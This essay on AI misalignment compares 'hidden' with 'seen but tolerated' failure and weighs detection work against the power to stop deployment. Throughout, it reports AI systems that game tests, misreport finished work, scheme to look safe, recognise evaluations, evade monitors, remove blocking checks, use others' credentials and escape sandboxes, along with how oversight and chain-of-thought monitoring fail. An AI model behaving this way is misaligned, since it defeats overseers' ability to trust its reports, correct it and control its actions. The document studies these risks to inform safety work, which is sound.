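# Safety measures for AI misalignment that is seen but not acted on

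## Two ways misalignment can end in disaster: unseen, or seen and tolerated

In AI safety research, misalignment is an AI system's tendency to pursue aims, or act in ways, that its developers and users did not intend. A coding agent that regularly rewrites the tests its code should pass, so that they report success, is misaligned because the tendency persists and nobody asked for it, whereas a chatbot that gives a wrong date once has only made an error. Most such misalignment does limited damage. Researchers worry about it because developers are giving AI systems longer tasks and wider access to computers, and a capable system with unintended aims could eventually use these against the developers.

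The worst outcome in this literature is AI takeover. Sam Clarke and Sammy Martin, who compared seven published takeover scenarios in 2021, define it as a scenario in which AI systems make "the most consequential decisions about the future" and have goals "that aren't desirable by human standards". The definition covers a violent seizure of power, as well as a slow handover in which nobody dies but people end up unable to control what happens. It excludes disasters in which a system does what a malicious person wants.

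Misalignment could lead to disaster in two ways. In a hidden scenario, the system conceals its misalignment until it is too late to respond. In an open scenario, people see the misalignment and keep developing or deploying the system.

Hidden scenarios usually involve scheming, which means behaving well to gain trust or power while pursuing other aims. Suppose a company trains a model to do office work, and training happens to leave it with an aim of its own, such as avoiding shutdown. The model understands its situation well enough to predict that bad behaviour would lead to retraining. So it does the office work well, passes its safety tests and is deployed in banks, ministries and power companies. It changes its behaviour only when those institutions can no longer remove it. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) gives the basic reason to fear this. A system that seeks influence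 will score well in training because scoring well helps it gain influence, so developers cannot use good scores to tell it apart from a system that does what they want. Christiano does not claim to know how often training would produce such systems. Ajeya Cotra's essay *Without specific countermeasures* (2022) adds the assumption that companies work hard on everyday safety but take only the most obvious precautions against takeover. She uses this assumption as a starting point for discussion and does not assert that it is true.

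In an open scenario, people see the misalignment and tolerate it, so the AI doesn't need to deceive them successfully. *Catastrophe through Chaos* (2025), by Marius Hobbhahn of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, describes one such scenario. AI agents regularly try to switch off the guardrails that slow them down and to deceive their users and developers. Their more ambitious attempts fail because people catch them, but some of the agents' mistakes cost lives. The developers compare these accidents to those of self-driving cars, and when asked why they still use the agents, they answer, "Yeah, they sometimes do that. But they are also really good at coding". Hobbhahn grants that they are right about the early systems, whose benefits exceed their harms. The danger comes from the much more capable successors, for which the companies have no adequate safeguards. A rogue AI is only one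 of several possible endings in his story, alongside war and human power grabs, so the story illustrates how people might come to tolerate misalignment better than it shows that tolerance leads to takeover.

A scenario is hidden if the people who could respond do not learn of the misalignment in time. Scheming alone does not make a scenario hidden. In Hobbhahn's scenario, for example, the agents scheme and everyone knows it.

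They would often learn of it from a warning shot, which is a visible failure short of catastrophe that shows a system or type of system to be dangerous. Christiano's hypothetical examples are an automated corporation that takes the money and runs, and a law enforcement system that starts seizing resources and defending itself when people try to decommission it. He warns that a society good at stopping small failures may never see a medium-sized one. A failure large enough to alarm people may also damage the institutions that would have to respond.

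### From observation to a repair that works

Christiano gave a small example of misalignment in a story he published in 2021. An automated factory colludes with the auditors who value its output, and the owner receives an excellent quarterly report with no revenue behind it. Five things must happen before the owner is safe from a repeat:

1. Someone observes the behaviour. An employee compares the report with the bank account.
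2. Someone recognises it as misalignment. The employee concludes that the systems have learned to produce good reports by any available means, and does not blame the gap on bookkeeping.
3. The finding reaches a person with the power to act, in this case the owner or the company that trained the systems.
4. That person acts, by withdrawing the systems or ordering their retraining.
5. The action works. The retrained systems report honest figures, and have not merely learned to collude in ways that the bank account does not reveal.

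All five steps must happen before the system's position becomes irreversible. Each step depends on the ones before it, so doing one step very well helps little if another almost always fails.

In the hidden scenario, nobody notices the misalignment because testers and users see only good behaviour. A regulator with the power to close a data centre therefore has no reason to use it. Some evidence suggests that misalignment is getting harder to notice. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis guided by more than 100 experts, found that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real deployment and exploit loopholes in evaluations. It concludes that dangerous capabilities could escape notice before release. A model that recognises a test isn't necessarily misaligned, but its good behaviour in the test becomes weaker evidence of how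 it behaves elsewhere.

In the open scenario, somebody has completed the first step by noticing the problem, but a later step fails. Kendiukhov's *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (2026) describes an extreme version (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). In this scenario, AI systems only slightly better than human experts work with human sympathisers on an engineered virus. The work is slow, and parts of it appear in public blog posts. Nobody stops it because the people who care lack power and those with power are busy, believe the concern is overblown, or are taking part. Kendiukhov supports this low opinion of human competence with anecdotes about carelessness at AI companies. The anecdotes make lapses in supervision plausible, but they are much weaker evidence that people would keep ignoring a danger as obvious as the one he describes.

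Sensible people can also fail at the fourth step. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which acting early can entrench measures that do not work and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. A minister who has seen worrying test results may therefore have defensible reasons for doing nothing, just as a minister who has not seen them may do nothing.

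To keep its misalignment hidden, an AI system must be capable enough to outwit the people who test it. If people see the misalignment and tolerate it, a less capable system may be enough to cause disaster, because they give it resources and leave it running, for profit or because they fear rivals. Martin and Clarke argue more generally that the better people's decisions are, the more capable a system has to be to take over.

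### Four scenarios, from hidden to visible

Four of the scenarios that Clarke and Martin compare show how much lies between the two extremes.

The scenario with the most hidden misalignment is the second part of *What failure looks like*. Influence-seeking systems spread through the economy by making themselves useful and looking as innocuous as possible. Eventually society could not recover if many automated systems failed together. Then, probably during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, the systems stop behaving as intended because they now have more to gain from controlling what follows the collapse. Christiano still expects occasional serious failures along the way and a general understanding of the danger, but people have no reliable way to tell how large the danger is, and precautions are expensive. Martin and Clarke read the same story as containing an escalating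 series of disasters that people fail to heed, which would make the misalignment much more visible. Christiano's text only partly supports that reading, since he says that medium-sized warning shots may never come.

The first part of Christiano's essay is harder to classify as unseen or seen, because nobody is hiding a plan but nobody can quite say what is wrong. AI systems pursue goals that people can measure in place of the goals people have. A police system, for example, lowers reported crime by suppressing complaints. Many citizens have a vague sense that something is amiss. Educated people disagree, with reason, because people really are getting richer for a while and the systems' conduct resembles ordinary corporate lobbying. Christiano thinks there may be no single point at which most people agree that things have gone wrong. The evidence is visible, but the second step, recognition,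 fails. A few states do recognise the danger and slow down, and they fall behind economically and militarily.

Christiano's 2021 story, "Another (outer) alignment failure story", has far more visible trouble. "Outer" means that the fault lies in the training objective, which rewards systems for making the world look good to human judges. Besides the colluding factory, the story includes an AI financial adviser that puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a war game in which drones let the enemy take a city so long as corrupted communications make everything look fine. People respond every time. They penalise fraud that comes to light later, audit the auditors and install more cameras. This works for years, but the automated economy grows too complicated for people to check, and eventually the systems for detecting problems fail without any report showing it. The fifth step fails repeatedly,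 in ways nobody can distinguish from success, until the first step fails as well. The story doesn't fit well at a single point on the scale, because the trouble is visible for most of the story and hidden at the end.

"Production Web", a story from Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), is nearest the visible end. "Multipolar" means that many systems share power. In the story, companies automate their management, then their engineering, and come to trade mostly with one another, each roughly maximising its output. Their boards become unsure whether the companies serve humanity or merely appease it. In one of Critch's three versions, people ask their governments to shut the web down, and the governments find no way to do so without civil war. Humanity eventually reaches "collective certainty" that the companies' objectives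 are misaligned. By then no one can stop the facilities, because they are too well defended and people depend on them too heavily for basic needs. The fourth step therefore fails, partly because the second took so long. Critch adds that aligning or shutting down one system or company may not help, since competition would replace it with another.

Clarke and Martin offer a reason why warning shots are more frequent in "Another (outer) alignment failure story" than in the first part of *What failure looks like*, and more frequent still in "Production Web". They compare the training objective to a window onto the world. A wide window, with much human feedback and many indicators, captures most accidents, so training discourages them. A crude measure such as output captures few of the things people care about, so systems cause more accidents that training does nothing to prevent but people notice.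 This reasoning assumes that companies deploy systems before the systems can foresee that an accident would get them shut down. Systems that can foresee this from the start have reason to wait, so even a crude objective may produce few warnings.

### Cases near the border

Real misbehaviour can be harder to classify than these stories. Suppose a few engineers discover that a new model lies about its work, but they discuss it only among themselves, and the release goes ahead because nobody tells the board. This is by definition an open scenario, with a failure at the third step, but to the board and any regulator it looks exactly like a hidden one. "Seen" therefore has to mean more than that someone noticed the problem. Better tests would add little here, because the engineers already know. The company needs a route from them to someone who can stop the release. One such route is an embedded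 evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing access inside a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models).

In another case, everyone sees the misbehaviour and takes it for a glitch. Often they will be right. Kendiukhov recounts an episode at OpenAI in which a coding mistake reversed the sign of a model's reward signal. Human raters had marked sexually explicit text very low, so the reversed signal drove the model to produce as much of it as possible, and the staff, who were asleep, noticed only after the training run had finished. An engineer can find and correct a reversed sign, but the first signs of a dangerous aim might look just as silly. If the system has disguised its conduct as a malfunction, the scenario is hidden. If people misread visible behaviour without being deceived, they need a better diagnosis. Interpretability, the study of a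 model's internal computations to learn what it represents and aims at, might supply one. Developers can also act before they have a diagnosis by using a stop condition, a rule fixed in advance that names the evidence on which training or deployment must halt. That evidence can be the behaviour alone, whatever its cause.

The hardest case is misbehaviour that people see and patch while its cause remains. The danger depends on how far case-by-case fixes can cure misbehaviour, which Martin and Clarke call "hackability". They argue that its effect on safety is U-shaped. If patches always work, developers can make systems safe by fixing each failure. If patches never work, failures accumulate early and may frighten people into slowing down. The middle is most dangerous, where patches work on weaker systems and fail on stronger ones, because each success encourages people to hand over more control.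 Patching can also turn a visible problem into a hidden one. Christiano points out that giving more influence to systems that seem nice makes seeming nice the best strategy for gaining influence. A developer who trains away each visible lie may get an honest model, or a model that lies only where nobody checks. In the second case, the developer's records would wrongly show the problem as solved.

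These cases bear on how to divide limited money, talent and political attention. Detection measures, such as evaluations and interpretability, make people more likely to see misalignment in time. Response measures, such as binding stop conditions, liability and agreements among competitors, make it more likely that misalignment, once seen, leads to a stop or a real repair. Response measures have nothing to act on while misalignment stays hidden, and another test does little when everybody already knows the system is misaligned. If one kind of scenario is likelier, which measures deserve more effort, and how much more?

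## The case for putting detection and interpretability first

People who expect the hidden scenario usually want detection measures to come first. They argue that a capable system gains by looking safe, so good behaviour in tests is weak evidence that it is safe. They also argue that developers and governments would stop or repair a system they knew was dangerous. On this view, decision-makers lack knowledge more than power or will, so effort should go into producing that knowledge.

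Cotra's 2022 essay and the writing of her colleague Holden Karnofsky provide most of the detailed argument for the claims about AI systems. The claim about people is less secure. Cotra deliberately sets aside how people would respond to warning signs, and she is less optimistic than many safety researchers that companies will pause when their systems become dangerous.

### Why a capable system would look safe

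In Cotra's hypothetical scenario, a company called Magma trains a model called Alex by rewarding good performance on many kinds of task. Human judges supply much of the reward. Magma wants Alex to do scientific research, so it trains Alex to make plans and to understand how the world works. Alex also comes to understand its own situation, including how its designers built it and what mistakes they tend to make. Because human judgement has systematic errors, a deceptive answer sometimes earns more reward than an honest one. Training therefore pushes Alex to appear safe at all times and to mislead the judges when doing so earns more reward.

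Karnofsky gives a smaller version of the argument in *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, on his blog Cold Takes. Suppose a judge holds a mistaken view about history and marks the correct answer wrong. A model in training could learn to answer honestly or to give whatever answer the judge will believe. The second strategy scores equally well when the judge is right and better when the judge is wrong, so in the long run training favours it. This doesn't require malice, because Karnofsky means only that an AI system "aims" for something the way a chess program "aims" for checkmate, by picking moves that lead there.

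Such a model does limited damage in the laboratory. Cotra expects the trouble to come after deployment, when many copies of Alex do research faster than people can follow. Alex does best by behaving well and cheating occasionally while people are in control. Once their control slips, its best strategy, whatever its aim, is to seize control of its rewards and stop anyone from taking them back.

Passing a safety test is much weaker evidence that a model is safe if a dangerous model could recognise the test. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has a dangerous aim, and that a safe model passes the test 95% of the time. If a dangerous model would pass only 20% of the time, a pass lowers that estimate to about 2%. If a dangerous model can recognise the test and passes 90% of the time, a pass lowers it only to about 9.5%. Further tests of the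 same kind add little evidence, because a model that recognised the first will probably recognise the others.

Trying to repair a model by training away its visible misbehaviour can teach it to hide that misbehaviour. Christiano (2026) reports in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that models sometimes respond to penalties for cheating by cheating more cleverly.

Cotra's conclusion depends on her assumptions that precautions are minimal and that companies race ahead without pausing. She says that events are very unlikely to unfold exactly as in her story. The story gives a reason to expect concealment from very capable systems, but does not establish how capable they must be before concealment works.

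### Catching misalignment and training again

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) proposes a plan to address this worry, named after the barriers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter. The essay says that researchers probably won't soon understand alignment well enough to predict whether a given training run will produce a safe model. It therefore argues that developers should expect some attempts to fail and make sure they notice the failures.

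The plan is to repeat a cycle of training and auditing. A developer takes a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and trains it to be a helpful and honest assistant. Researchers audit the model several times during this training, using many methods in parallel. If an audit turns up a warning sign, they look for the cause in the training logs and data, or by testing earlier versions of the model. They then rewind the training as far as necessary, change whatever seems to have caused the problem, and train again. They repeat this until the audits find nothing. After release they keep monitoring the model, and if a serious new warning sign appears, they look for its cause in the same way. If training keeps failing in the same way, they change plans and explain why alignment looks intractable.

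Searching for a cause separates this plan from the case-by-case patching that Martin and Clarke worry about. It also makes the plan more expensive, since the cause may lie early in a costly training run.

Anthropic is betting that the loop will end after a fairly small number of rounds, and that a model which then passes every audit is very likely to be aligned. The second bet depends on audit methods that fail for different reasons. If six methods each missed a dangerous model 30% of the time, and their misses were independent, all six would miss it less than once in a thousand times. If the same weakness caused every miss, all six would still miss it 30% of the time.

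Repeated use also weakens the methods. Each round discards models that fail the audits, so a developer who runs enough rounds may end up selecting a misaligned model that passes them. Anthropic thinks a developer with excellent versions of every method might run thousands of rounds without much harm, but one with two or three methods could have problems after a handful.

Developers have already carried out parts of the loop on real models. Anthropic found that partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 cheated on coding tasks, and it partially corrected this by adjusting the training. HotNews.ro's *Angajați ai celor mai mari companii de AI se tem*, a Romanian account of reporting by Axios, describes a larger case, in which Anthropic's researchers undid three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026 after discovering unwanted behaviour. A later internal review flagged problems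 in more than 10% of the model's active training environments, including opportunities to cheat. This suggests that a developer may still have many problems to find after discovering the first.

The plan covers systems about as capable as human experts. Anthropic expects both bets to become worse as systems grow much better than people at reasoning, and hopes that aligned human-level systems will by then be doing much of the safety research. In 2025 it also wrote that it had seen essentially no naturally occurring misalignment that thorough testing before release clearly could not have caught. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) is less reassuring. It reports new kinds of failure that existing tests had missed and that appeared only when staff began using a long-running model internally. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. Better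 tests might have caught them in advance, so the two reports don't strictly conflict, but OpenAI learned what to test for from the failures themselves.

### What each tool can show

A behavioural evaluation is a fixed set of tasks with criteria for good and bad conduct. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tests of the company's GPT-6.2 models for attacks on infrastructure outside the assigned task, concealment of obstacles from users, and several other known faults. Because the tasks stay the same, developers can compare one model with the next and notice when an old fault returns. But they learn much less about faults nobody has thought of.

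OpenAI watches its models during training and real use, and gives auditing agents a great deal of computing power to look for failures. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the agents found, among other failures, models that used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed checks that blocked their progress, and fabricated records without telling the user. These findings show that a model will do these things under some conditions, but not whether it has a lasting aim that explains them.

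Researchers can practise auditing for hidden objectives on a model whose objective their colleagues have planted. In Anthropic's auditing game of 2025, one group trained a language model to exploit known flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. Three of them identified it using interpretability, searches of the training data and unusual prompts. The fourth team, which could only query the model, did not.

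Anthropic concluded that several independent methods can reveal facts about a model's alignment that ordinary testing does not readily show, but it described the trial's conditions as relatively favourable. An auditor of a commercial model cannot be sure there is anything to find, and has nobody to confirm a correct answer. A planted aim may also be easier to find than one that arose by itself. Other researchers have since run similar games. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, used one to compare ten methods of detecting sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance in a test.

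Many current models also write out their reasoning before they act, and developers can read this "chain of thought" for signs of bad intent. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, calls the method promising but possibly fragile. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone.

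However, the reasoning is an incomplete record. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers added hints to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava later found that a hint can shape the written steps without being explicitly mentioned, so these figures may understate how faithful the reasoning is.

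Supporters of this view are drawn to interpretability because it could supply evidence that does not depend on what a model does or writes. Dictionary learning, one of the methods that worked in the auditing game, breaks a model's internal activity into many components that researchers can try to label. Activation probes detect particular patterns in that activity. In OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), probes are the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, ahead of AI reviewers, investigating agents and human responders. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company has also agreed to let researchers from Goodfire, an interpretability company, work inside OpenAI.

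Neither technique can yet determine a model's aims. A probe responds to patterns it was trained to detect, and Anthropic acknowledges that translating a model's internals into concepts such as "goal" loses something. For now, researchers can use interpretability to decide where to look and to corroborate a suspicion, but not to certify that a model has no dangerous aim.

### Evidence that misbehaviour is becoming harder to see

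The second premise becomes stronger if models increasingly recognise tests. In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test, rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. In newer work, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar real coding sessions. According to Infobae, the models wrote that they were being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test attempts, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the real sessions.

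The study's other result fits poorly with the argument from concealment. A model that behaves well only for examiners should respect warnings more often in tests than in real sessions. All six models respected them less often in tests, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Success in the tests depended on what the model guessed the test was for. Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts where they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% of those where they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material. The tests were only approximately matched to real sessions, and six models is a small sample, but the study gives no sign of models hiding bad conduct from examiners.

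It does support the narrower claim that a model can behave very differently in a test than it does elsewhere. Tests still had some value, because OpenAI found that models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use. That helps a developer choose between two models, but it helps much less with deciding whether either is safe. The trend towards evaluation awareness has continued, with OpenAI reporting more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

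Developers have also lost ground on monitorability, which AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported an encouraging finding that frontier models had little ability to control what they wrote in their reasoning. Six months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and said in its own documentation, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, that the model's reasoning contained less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models.

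OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, examines what makes models easier or harder to monitor through their written reasoning. The researchers measured how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well they can control what they write. Models that were better at predicting text, and models with certain design changes, could do more without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text from other models could increase models' control over what they wrote. The researchers conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up.

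OpenAI acknowledges that both measures are proxies. The Russian business magazine Инк reports that in separate trials, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at getting past a monitor. The hidden scenario requires a model that can conceal something, but this ability is little evidence of how often the model would use it.

Evidence from outside the company supports the same conclusion. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) draws on 25 expert interviews to assess how the oversight of AI systems might deteriorate. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reports from AISI's tests that many of the properties monitorability depends on were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), gives some of the figures: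 without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a previous best of about six minutes.

AISI also instructed models to try to escape a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a system can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, against less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes runs in which the model refused to try, which made up 64% of all runs. The experiment measured what the model could do when told to escape, and the monitor still caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

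A monitor can miss more violations when it has more information. Exame reports a simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of GPT-6 Astra's violations. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI has not said how many records the comparison used or why the monitor got worse. AISI suggests that models from one family may share blind spots. Shared blind spots would undermine a plan that relies on several independent checks.

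Developers can partly make up for this by spending more on computing power. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* found that a weak monitor catches more of a strong model's misbehaviour when given more computing power, and that asking the model follow-up questions also helps. Developers can also use a smaller model that reasons for longer, which matches the larger model's ability and is easier to monitor but costs more to run.

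The research group EleutherAI has built a mathematical model in which cooperative and uncooperative AI systems both help to build their successors. On its central assumptions, uncooperative behaviour settles at about 25% of the AI work. Detection and repair would have to be three to six times more effective than the researchers assume to bring this just under 10%, their threshold for high risk. Many of the inputs are guesses, so the direction of the result deserves more weight than the exact figures. The researchers also found that for every trajectory that goes well, another goes badly but looks almost the same from outside, which is a reason to want better instruments. However, the three-to-six-fold improvement is for detection and repair together, so the result does not favour spending on detection alone.

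### Would people act if they knew?

Nothing so far shows that a developer who finds a dangerous aim will act on it. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Mowshowitz praises OpenAI for taking its long-running model offline in July 2026, but thinks observers have grown "numb" to misalignment and expect companies to respond only when it gets in the way of a planned release. Such a company could use better detection to patch more faults without fixing their cause. Anthropic's plan also depends on developers acting on what they find. It says decisions about warning signs must take account of competitors and regulation, and that the plan may fail if developers don't have time to make their systems demonstrably safe.

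Supporters of detection can reply that people hesitate because the evidence is poor. Karnofsky expects warning signs to be confusing and ambiguous, and to arrive in a fast-moving situation with many incentives to release models. When the signs are ambiguous, a company with a product to sell can choose the harmless explanation. That explanation would be harder to defend to a board or a minister if researchers could trace a behaviour to an aim inside the model and correctly predict when the behaviour would recur. On this view, better knowledge would produce some of the will to act.

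OpenAI's monitoring modestly supports the reply. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation escaped their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the breach. The replay cannot show that staff would have used those hours well, and OpenAI already knew how the attack had gone. In September, however, a model in training reached the live internet. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

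Technical evidence can also change what senior people ask for. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for "extreme caution" in an essay in September 2026. According to Business Today's *‘No one is prepared for the consequences’*, the essay described the monitoring of reasoning as becoming less dependable. Such evidence may have influenced him, but he asked for more than better detection. He wrote that broader interventions were needed and urged companies to slow down and coordinate.

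The reply is convincing when people don't act because they are genuinely unsure what they have seen. A regulator who can't tell a glitch from a dangerous aim would decide better with a clearer finding. But the reply is much weaker when the obstacle is cost, since proof of a dangerous aim doesn't make it cheaper to withdraw a profitable model while a rival keeps selling one. Detection can then help only by making the danger look larger than the cost, and whether that leads to action depends on who faces the danger and who pays the cost.

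### What would count against this view

Good evidence that today's models are not concealing anything would make detection less urgent. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes Apollo Research's plan to look for such evidence by putting a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. The team will assess whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers, whether strong tests can elicit subversion, whether models have attempted it in internal use, and whether the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. If the team established that there was no incentive and that an attempt would be visible, concealed misalignment would look less likely in those models, though later models would need a new assessment.

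As another check, EleutherAI proposes running new audits on old models to learn how much the original audits missed. Anthropic's published results suggest that newer audits find more misbehaviour in the same model, which supports the view that knowledge of misalignment is scarce. If new audits stopped finding more problems in old models but still found new ones in recent models, researchers could be more confident that they were detecting most misbehaviour.

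The case for putting detection first would also be weaker if detection proved too hard. Anthropic recommends that researchers who know every audit try to build a misaligned model that passes them all. If they repeatedly succeeded, a clean audit would be weak evidence that a model is aligned, and if improved audits also kept failing to catch such models, developers would have a reason to hold back systems they cannot check. If the researchers failed, that would be only mildly reassuring, because they can try only a few of the many ways a model might be misaligned.

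The premise that developers would act if they understood the danger can be tested without advances in interpretability. If they repeatedly had clear evidence of dangerous misalignment, understood it, and carried on, then a lack of knowledge would not explain their failure to act.

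## The case for putting the power to stop first

People who expect the open scenario usually want response measures to come first. They think developers and governments will see the misalignment clearly enough to worry about it but will carry on because the systems are useful and stopping is expensive. They believe another worrying test result would change little, so they want effort to go into rules and institutions that can make a developer stop when it would prefer to continue.

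Martin and Clarke's 2021 comparison of takeover stories explains why this view needs an account of human behaviour. In a sudden takeover, the system wins before anyone can respond, so the story requires little more than a decision to build or release it. In a slow takeover, people deploy misaligned systems for years, try to improve them and sometimes live through small disasters, so anyone telling the story must explain why so many companies and governments keep going. Martin and Clarke add that a story is less plausible if many separate decisions must all go wrong, and more plausible if it ends the same way whatever people choose. Supporters therefore need to show that ordinary incentives would repeatedly produce the bad decisions.

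They give four reasons to expect that people will see misalignment but not act on it. People can already see misbehaviour, the systems are worth using despite it, anyone who stops alone falls behind competitors, and people can always dispute what the evidence means.

### Misbehaving systems that people keep using

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt describes everyday misbehaviour by AI models. He had mostly used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced, on long, difficult tasks whose results are hard to check. The models oversold their work, played down problems, and stopped early while claiming to have finished. In one case he asked Opus 4.5 to change how a program handled simultaneous tasks. It wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program running on the old ones, so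 the existing tests passed without testing anything new. It called this an "additive approach". In another case a model ran a setup script that failed, then told him only that the job was done. On some kinds of task he saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time, though he doesn't know how widely that figure applies.

The models usually admitted these things when Greenblatt asked. He suspects they had picked up a jumble of habits that training rewarded because graders could not check the work properly. He does not think they had coherent aims of their own or were sabotaging him, but he still thinks the problem would eventually be catastrophic if nobody solved it.

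He also kept using the models. He wrote a checklist for them to complete before stopping, and a program that would not let them exit until they reported completing it. Sometimes they reported this falsely. He then had other AIs review the work, but some accepted the misleading write-ups. He estimated that such measures resolved about 80% of one problem and 50% of a related one, while making the work slower and more bloated.

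Greenblatt was sensible to keep using the models, because he got more done with them than without them, even with the time he lost to their failures. He worries about misalignment far more than most customers do, so a typical business would have even less reason to give the models up. His experience is limited as evidence, because he was pushing the models to the edge of their abilities, where he thinks misbehaviour is most common, and because little was at stake. It shows only that people will tolerate visible misalignment when it does little harm, and they might not tolerate it if it were dangerous.

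On his blog Astral Codex Ten in 2023, Scott Alexander imagined a dangerous case in which people hand most of the economy to AI systems that are only mostly aligned. Perhaps nobody notices the misalignment, he wrote, or "maybe we do know, but we don't care". He compared the systems' owners to medieval lords, who did not need to believe their serfs loved them. The lords calculated, correctly, that the serfs would keep working as long as the lords kept their side of the bargain and could crush any challenger.

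The comparison also suggests how toleration could go wrong. A lord could rely on his calculation as long as he stayed stronger than his serfs, but AI developers are working to make their systems more capable every year. Alexander makes the remark in a scenario that humanity survives by "incredible good luck". Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster he consulted, gave a similar scenario only about a 5% chance of working.

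### Why knowing may not be enough

A company that withdraws a misaligned model loses revenue immediately and may lose customers to its rivals. Alexander thinks countries could face the same pressure. He writes that Native peoples in the Americas understood that Europeans threatened their independence, but a leader losing a war would still invite one European power in, and his enemies would then need help from another. Similarly, the United States might adopt AI in a few key areas to gain an advantage over China, and China might do the same, with both putting off the problem of misalignment.

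The pressure is weaker for a developer with a long lead. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story, the company OpenBrain, which dominates the American race, learns that its most capable model is misaligned and shuts it down. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), AI Futures Project instead gives OpenBrain two rivals only a month behind, which the group considers closer to the situation at the start of 2026. A company in that position would find it much harder to shut down its model.

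People who want to continue can usually find room to doubt the evidence. Greenblatt says that many people, especially employees of AI companies, believe current systems are trying to do what they should. Anthropic's published assessments of Opus 4.5 and 4.6 suggest very well-aligned models. Greenblatt attributes the difference from his own experience partly to his unusual tasks and partly to Anthropic tuning its models to its own measures, and he suspects that commercial incentives may also play a part. All of this can happen without anyone lying. For many of his own examples, he cannot say how much the model was unwilling to do the work and how much it was unable.

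Researchers often can't settle such disputes by running more tests. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that experiments cannot fully explain why misaligned behaviour emerges or confidently prevent it. An executive can therefore accept every observation and still argue that the cause is harmless. Alexander expects a further complication, because people may think some AI systems are misaligned and others are fine.

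People who agree about the danger may still disagree about whether it is time to stop. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes an essay calling for caution by Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". The phrase "much longer" sets no date and specifies no finding that would require a halt. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the same month, and someone who fully agreed with Pachocki could have approved the release.

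Supporters conclude from these premises that more evidence will not get a model stopped. That conclusion is too strong where people's doubts are genuine, but observers could check whether they are over several rounds of evidence. If a developer's objections keep changing as the evidence improves but its decision stays the same, something other than doubt is keeping the model in use.

Greenblatt's forecast partly supports them. He thinks the biggest safety problem around the time AI systems take over AI research will probably be highly capable systems that do poor work and make it look good. He believes people could notice this, but companies would be biased against noticing it, and it might be hard to fix. He also imagines more capable systems raising many alarms about one another's conduct. This would be obviously frightening, but "that doesn't mean it would be resolvable". But he becomes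 much more worried about scheming if models start to reason in ways that people cannot read, and he thinks they probably will before AI research is fully automated. The same developers could therefore face visible misalignment first and hidden misalignment later.

### Fixes that work until they fail

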